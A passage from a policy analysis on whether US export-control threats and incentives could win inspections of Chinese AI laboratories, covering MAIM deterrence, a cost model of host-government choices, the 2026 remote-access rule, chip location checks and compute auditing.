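Proposals to inspect a rival's AI projects come mostly from a debate about how states might stop each other from building dangerous systems. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted that major powers would sabotage any rival project that approached superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. The sabotage would be covert at first and involve missiles if necessary, and the expectation of it would discourage everyone from trying. The paper called this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

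They also argued that a state able to sabotage a project could use that ability to demand inspections instead of relying on spies alone. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post about the paper's recommendations, lists physical inspections of data centers, round-the-clock monitoring with tamper-evident cameras, and detailed records of who owns which chips. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied to critics that states will not hurry to accept verification without a strong reason, and that deterrence would give them one.

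*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from MIRI, a research institute that favors halting advanced AI development, argues that this reasoning is circular. A state should sabotage a project only if the project has crossed some agreed line, but the state can't tell whether that has happened without inspections, and it can get inspections only by threatening sabotage. To avoid this problem, MIRI suggests threatening assets with no clear connection to dangerous AI, a form of pressure it calls apparently unprecedented.

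A blacklisting threat avoids the circle because refusing inspection is what triggers it, and the United States can observe a refusal without knowing what happens inside the building. The sixty-day policy is a small precedent for this kind of pressure, since MOFCOM opened most of the sites on the October 2022 list after BIS announced its deadlines.

Blacklisting is also much easier to carry out than sabotage, because BIS only has to publish a rule. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organization RAND, objects that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattack, deterrence would depend on missiles alone, which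 would be dangerously unstable. A trade threat can provoke retaliation, as China's rare-earth controls showed, but it starts much further from war.

A threat to a laboratory's supplies is, however, weaker than a military one. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that even military deterrence would only temporarily slow AI progress. MIRI's essay reports that in tabletop exercises on a US-China race, sabotage and even military strikes had never halted development. A laboratory that loses its American suppliers still has its data center, so threatening its supplies could more plausibly win access, or some delay, than end the project.

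Miles Brundage's chapter in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) is the closest published proposal to an inspection demand backed by export controls. Brundage would make access to new chips, chip design tools and large cloud services conditional on meeting safety and security standards, and auditors would verify compliance. Penalties would range from an end to exports, through tariffs and embargoes, to the threat of military action, each with a clear trigger. He assumes the parties have agreed on the standards. But an American demand under the EAR would rest on American rules alone, so the host government would have less reason to think it fair.

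Some critics of MAIM would make no such demand. Mazarr would have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI programs and have the United States hide, disperse and harden its own AI infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience and does not try to restrict the pace of progress. These measures may make war less likely, but they would make inspection harder. If China dispersed and concealed its data centers to protect them, the sites it opened to visitors would reveal less about its whole program.

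### A model of the host government's choice

The condition applied earlier to the lens maker and YMTC also works for an AI laboratory. With *r* and *a* in place of *p* and *q*, the host government does better to admit inspectors when

*c* < (*r* − *a*) × *L*.

Here *c* is the government's loss from granting access, in secrets, pride and precedent, and *L* is the loss from a listing. The chance of a listing is *r* if the government refuses access and *a* if it grants access. The right-hand side is the largest loss from access that the government will accept. The numbers below are invented.

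| Situation | *r* | *a* | *L* | Highest cost it will bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal is punished and access rewarded | 0.8 | 0.1 | 100 | 70 |
| The laboratory will probably be listed anyway | 0.8 | 0.7 | 100 | 10 |
| The United States seldom carries out the threat | 0.2 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 |
| The laboratory has other suppliers | 0.8 | 0.1 | 20 | 14 |
| Inspectors would probably find a violation | 0.8 | 0.9 | 100 | Less than zero |

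Making the punishment harsher is a poor way to make up for a broken promise. In the second row, doubling *L* raises the bearable cost only from 10 to 20, and *L* would have to reach 700 before the government would again bear a cost of 70. Reducing *a* from 0.7 to 0.1 would also bring the bearable cost back to 70, with no change in *L*.

In the last row, allowing a visit makes a listing more likely, so the government would refuse even if the visit had no other drawback. The threat of a listing therefore tends to get inspectors into sites where the government has little to hide, but not into the worst ones. This is one possible interpretation of the Chinese visits in 2022 and 2023.

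A refusal might still be useful to the United States as evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a rival that dismisses demands for transparency confirms its hostile intentions. As with the Chinese buyers in 2022, a refusal is evidence of hostility only if the host government usually admits inspectors to comparable sites.

The model leaves out the effect of one demand on the next. A government that gives in can expect further demands, and MIRI notes that states have reason to resist what it calls blackmail. This effect belongs in *c* in the formula, and could easily be the largest part of it.

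### How the terms differ for an AI laboratory

A laboratory's importance raises both *r* and *a*. American officials care more about a leading AI developer than about a lens maker, so they have a stronger motive to punish a refusal. They also have more reasons to list the developer whatever the inspectors find. For example, counting chips could not resolve the main allegations against DeepSeek. However, Beijing's knowledge that Commerce left an approved listing unpublished for fear of friction lowers *r*.

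The United States would find it hard to lower *a* by promising restraint, because a host government has to estimate *a* for the next administration as well as the present one. In 2015 Iran accepted intrusive inspections and limits on its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored the sanctions, although international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within the limits.

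The loss *L* depends on how much the laboratory still needs from American suppliers. It is high for a developer that plans to train its next model on Nvidia chips and low for one that has stockpiled them, rents computing abroad or can manage with Chinese processors. Chips that a laboratory already owns keep running after a listing, so the harm comes later, when competitors buy a new generation that it can't get. Brundage's chapter mentions remote off-switches as a last resort against buyers that leave a verification scheme. These would make the loss immediate but would also give every foreign buyer a reason to prefer chips without them.

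How large a trade penalty a government will accept to keep inspectors out depends on what it thinks it is protecting. If its leaders believe that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the others, no trade penalty is likely to outweigh the risk of exposing the project. MIRI makes this point about sabotage, and it applies even more strongly to trade penalties, which are a milder threat. But leaders may not see the race that way. Mazarr reports that most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* also criticizes the MAIM argument. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he and Oscar Delaney doubt that either country could gain a decisive lead, because the two are probably only months apart. An inspection demand should work better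 the more widely governments share these views.

Inspectors could also take commercial secrets. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that watching a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing its methods. The inspectors would work for the country where most of the laboratory's strongest competitors are based. An officer who only reads serial numbers in a server hall would learn little about training methods, so a narrow check should pose a fairly low risk to the host. A request for code, training records or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would put far more of the host's secrets at risk.

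The procedure is also slow, since the two deadlines add up to 120 days before the committee considers a case. MIRI worries that once AI systems do AI research without people, progress could be too fast for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years. Even if they are right, an inspection demand made when such research began might use up much of that time, so the United States would have to establish access well before a crisis.

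### What an end-use check could show at a data center

An export control officer starts from a shipment record. At a data center, the officer could compare serial numbers with that record, count the servers, and ask for contracts showing who owns and operates them. These checks are useful against diversion. The Bureau of Industry and Security reported to Congress that in March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send servers worth $2.5 billion to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. Visiting the declared buyer is the ordinary way to find out that such servers have been moved, but a visit may fail if officers choose the wrong site or the buyer has warning.

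| Question | Could one visit answer it? |
|---|---|
| Are the declared chips at the site? | Yes, for those the officer examines |
| Who holds them? | Often, though the real owner may hide behind another company |
| What did the laboratory train on them? | No, without access to software and records |
| What computing does it rent abroad? | No |
| Does it use smuggled or Chinese-made chips elsewhere? | No |

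The same processors can train a model, answer customers' questions or recommend videos, and the racks look alike whichever they are doing. According to Perry World House's chapter, external signals alone are unlikely to distinguish civilian from military computing, or authorized from unauthorized use. A laboratory could show the officer an ordinary commercial service and start a large training run on the same machines the next morning.

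A laboratory may own few of the chips it uses. If it rents them from a firm like Megaspeed, a check at its offices in China will not find them. Smuggled chips would not be on the officer's list, because no exporter declared the laboratory as their destination, and the host would be unlikely to show them to the officer.

In May 2025 BIS issued guidance treating advanced Chinese chips as likely made in breach of US export rules, so it claims some authority over their use. But MOFCOM arranges visits to confirm declared American shipments, and it would have no reason to help the United States inspect Chinese chips on this theory.

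Hardware is also an imperfect guide to how far a project has advanced. AI Frontiers gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised American officials in January 2025 because it took much less computing than they expected. A large purchase of chips, on the other hand, might be for an ordinary cloud service. Even an inspector who confirmed every chip in the building could therefore leave the United States underestimating or overestimating the project.

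These limits create a conflict between the two aims of an inspection. Beijing could most easily accept a visit that showed only that the declared machines were there, but such a visit would do little to help Washington judge whether the project was dangerous.

### Laboratories already cut off from American supplies

An end-use check requires a transaction in items subject to the EAR. If Coonen's account of the 2004 understanding is right, the United States must also request a check on the Chinese mainland within 180 days of shipment. A laboratory on the Entity List receives few legal shipments, and if it went 180 days without one, BIS would have no shipment recent enough to check. A UVL statement covers older transactions, but it does not bind the Chinese government.

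The threat fails for the same reason. A company that gets no American supplies has none to lose, so *L* falls toward zero and the host government won't open the site, whatever the values of *r* and *a*. Cutting off a laboratory therefore removes the leverage that might have got inspectors in.

Washington could respond by threatening others, such as the laboratory's parent company, its investors or unrelated Chinese importers. This would raise *L* and resembles MIRI's suggestion of threatening assets outside the AI project. It would also strengthen the objection that the sixty-day policy punishes companies for their government's conduct, because the threatened firms might have no connection with the laboratory.

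The alternative is to offer supplies in return for access. Suppose a license to buy American chips is worth *G* to the host government, and the chance of getting one is *g* with inspection and zero without. The government will then admit inspectors if the cost of doing so, *c*, is less than *g* × *G*. If *G* is 100 and *g* is 0.6, it will accept any cost below 60, even though a threat would have had no effect. Juster offered China something like this in 2004, and Brundage's chapter also recommends positive incentives.

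An offer requires the United States to give up more than a threat does. If the laboratory accepts, it gets chips that Washington was withholding because it feared what the laboratory would do with them. The exchange makes sense only if the United States learns enough from the inspections, or sets strict enough conditions on the chips, to outweigh the laboratory's added computing power. Inspections and conditions would probably never be enough for a laboratory that officials believe is working for the military.

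In July 2026 the United States rewarded the United Arab Emirates in roughly this way, allowing the Emirati government and certain companies to receive AI chips without a license, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026). The same announcement credited the Emirates with a commitment to preventing diversion and misuse of sensitive American technology. But the Emirates are a defense partner that promised to invest in American data centers, so their case is weak evidence of what a rival would accept.

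### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese laboratory could legally rent chips abroad that it could not import. An alert by the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to a 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed that opinion in 2014. An officer could check that a data center in Malaysia still had its Nvidia servers, but the owner was free to rent them to a Chinese customer.

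The new rule took effect on November 19. Exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data center providing "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The Bureau of Industry and Security will review applications case by case.

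Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that computing power is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure combines the number of operations a chip performs each second with the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 of these chips. Data centers count together if their operators have networked them to work as one.

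The license requirement also applies when a data center changes its customers after the chips arrive. If an operator in Thailand imports servers for local banks and later rents a large number of them to a Chinese developer, it then needs a license. Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain one. Those that continue without a license face future export restrictions.

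This is a demand for information and compliance backed by a threat to supplies, but it falls on the data center's owner instead of the laboratory. The owner must investigate who its customers are and who controls them. It has records of rented capacity that no visitor to the laboratory would see. It also has much to lose, because it will need new chips every few years, and little reason to protect a Chinese customer's secrets. In the model, *L* is high and *c* is low.

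The governments of these countries are in a similar position. The rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States that meet reporting requirements. BIS has also threatened to penalize countries that tolerate evasion. A government that wants a data center industry would lose a lot by blocking an American check and give up fairly little by allowing one. Singapore, for example, supported the check at Megaspeed without revealing any state secrets.

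The threat to countries lacks the clear triggers that the sixty-day policy had. In the rule's summary, BIS promises to monitor for tolerance of evasion and to consider "a range of consequences", but the summary sets no deadline and doesn't specify how much evasion counts as tolerance. This leaves BIS room to bargain, but a government can't tell exactly what it has to do to avoid those consequences.

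The rule also depends on facts that are hard to verify. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops, but the same chips can train a language model later the same day. A Chinese company could also rent 700 H200s from each of several unconnected data centers and stay below the threshold at each. It could not easily combine them for one large training run, but it could use them for experiments or to run finished models.

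BIS may enforce this rule more readily than it used the Entity List in 2026. According to its press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which suggests support above the department that held back the DeepSeek listing. The Megaspeed additions a week later also suggest readier enforcement. But both measures applied to parties outside China, so Beijing can't infer from them that Washington would list a laboratory in Hangzhou for refusing an inspection.

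### License conditions and chip-location proposals

Legal chip sales to China give the United States another opening to ask for access. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips there case by case, and it does not appear to have changed this policy since. According to its announcement, an applicant has to show three things:

1. The sale will not reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers.
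2. The Chinese buyer has export compliance procedures, including screening of its own customers.
3. An independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chip's performance and security.

None of these conditions gives American officials the right to see the chips after delivery. BIS could add a condition that does, as it has often required post-shipment verification in licenses for chipmaking equipment. The buyer would then know before the sale that BIS might deny its next license if it refused a visit. The buyer would risk its supplies again with each new generation of chips, so BIS would keep its leverage, which it loses once it adds a company to the Entity List. But BIS would have to make the visits, and it has not always done so when a license required them.

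In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, and members of both parties introduced a version in the House. As introduced, the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require that advanced chips have a means of location verification before they are exported. Sellers would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had gone to another place or user.

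One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies to a server at a known location. The server sends a request that only that chip can answer, because the chip holds a secret key. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. A reply within 5 milliseconds therefore proves that the chip is no more than 750 kilometers from the server, since the signal has to travel there and back. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip smuggled to Shenzhen could not answer a server in Singapore in less than 17 milliseconds. A slow reply alone does not prove that the chip is far away, because network congestion can also delay replies from a nearby chip.

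This would help most with chips that are not supposed to be in China. BIS could find missing ones without asking MOFCOM for anything, and could treat a chip that stopped responding much as it treats an unanswered request for a check. It would help less with chips sold legally to Chinese buyers, because timing can show that an H200 is somewhere near Shanghai, but not which company is using it or for what.

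Chinese customers and regulators might also refuse such chips. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers had called for chip tracking. Location checks don't require China to admit an inspector, but a government that suspects the chip of secretly sending information to Washington may consider it more intrusive than an inspection. If China turned to domestic chips, the United States would lose both the sales and the information.

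### Research on verifying what chips compute

Researchers are trying to find ways to verify what chips are used for, as well as where they are. Brundage's chapter cites *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues, as a reason for some optimism that hardware and software methods together could show whether computing was authorized.

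One approach would use special hardware to produce a signed statement that certain properties of a model had stayed the same, or that an operator had kept within a limit, without disclosing the model. *Superintelligence Strategy* favors a related method in which an AI system examines a laboratory's code and reports only whether it complies. A yes-or-no answer discloses almost nothing else, so this method would greatly reduce *c*. But both governments would have to trust the AI system that gave the answer and be sure that the laboratory was running the code it had shown.

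Inspectors could also audit a laboratory's computing. A chip can do only so much work in an hour, so inspectors who know how many chips the laboratory has can calculate its total capacity and subtract the uses it can document. Brundage's chapter calls the remainder "dark compute". Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours, and can document 20 million. The missing 1.6 million are equivalent to about 740 chips running in secret for the whole period. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, so a gap of 7 percent could conceal a substantial part of a training run.

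The calculation works only if the inspectors know about nearly all the chips. Undeclared data centers, smuggled processors and rented capacity would be missing from the total. An auditor would need wide access to a country's AI industry, but an end-use check covers one buyer's declared American goods.

Hendrycks and Khoja describe the work on location checks and data center inspections as early but promising. An August 2025 essay in AI Frontiers is more skeptical of AI-assisted verification, because the tools did not yet exist and might arrive only after AI had passed the critical thresholds. Brundage's chapter points to nuclear arms control, where negotiators and scientists needed years to develop agreements and the methods to verify them, and recommends starting with joint safety research, advance notice of major models and reciprocal visits to AI research facilities. Reciprocal visits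 would require American laboratories to admit Chinese visitors, which no export control requires.
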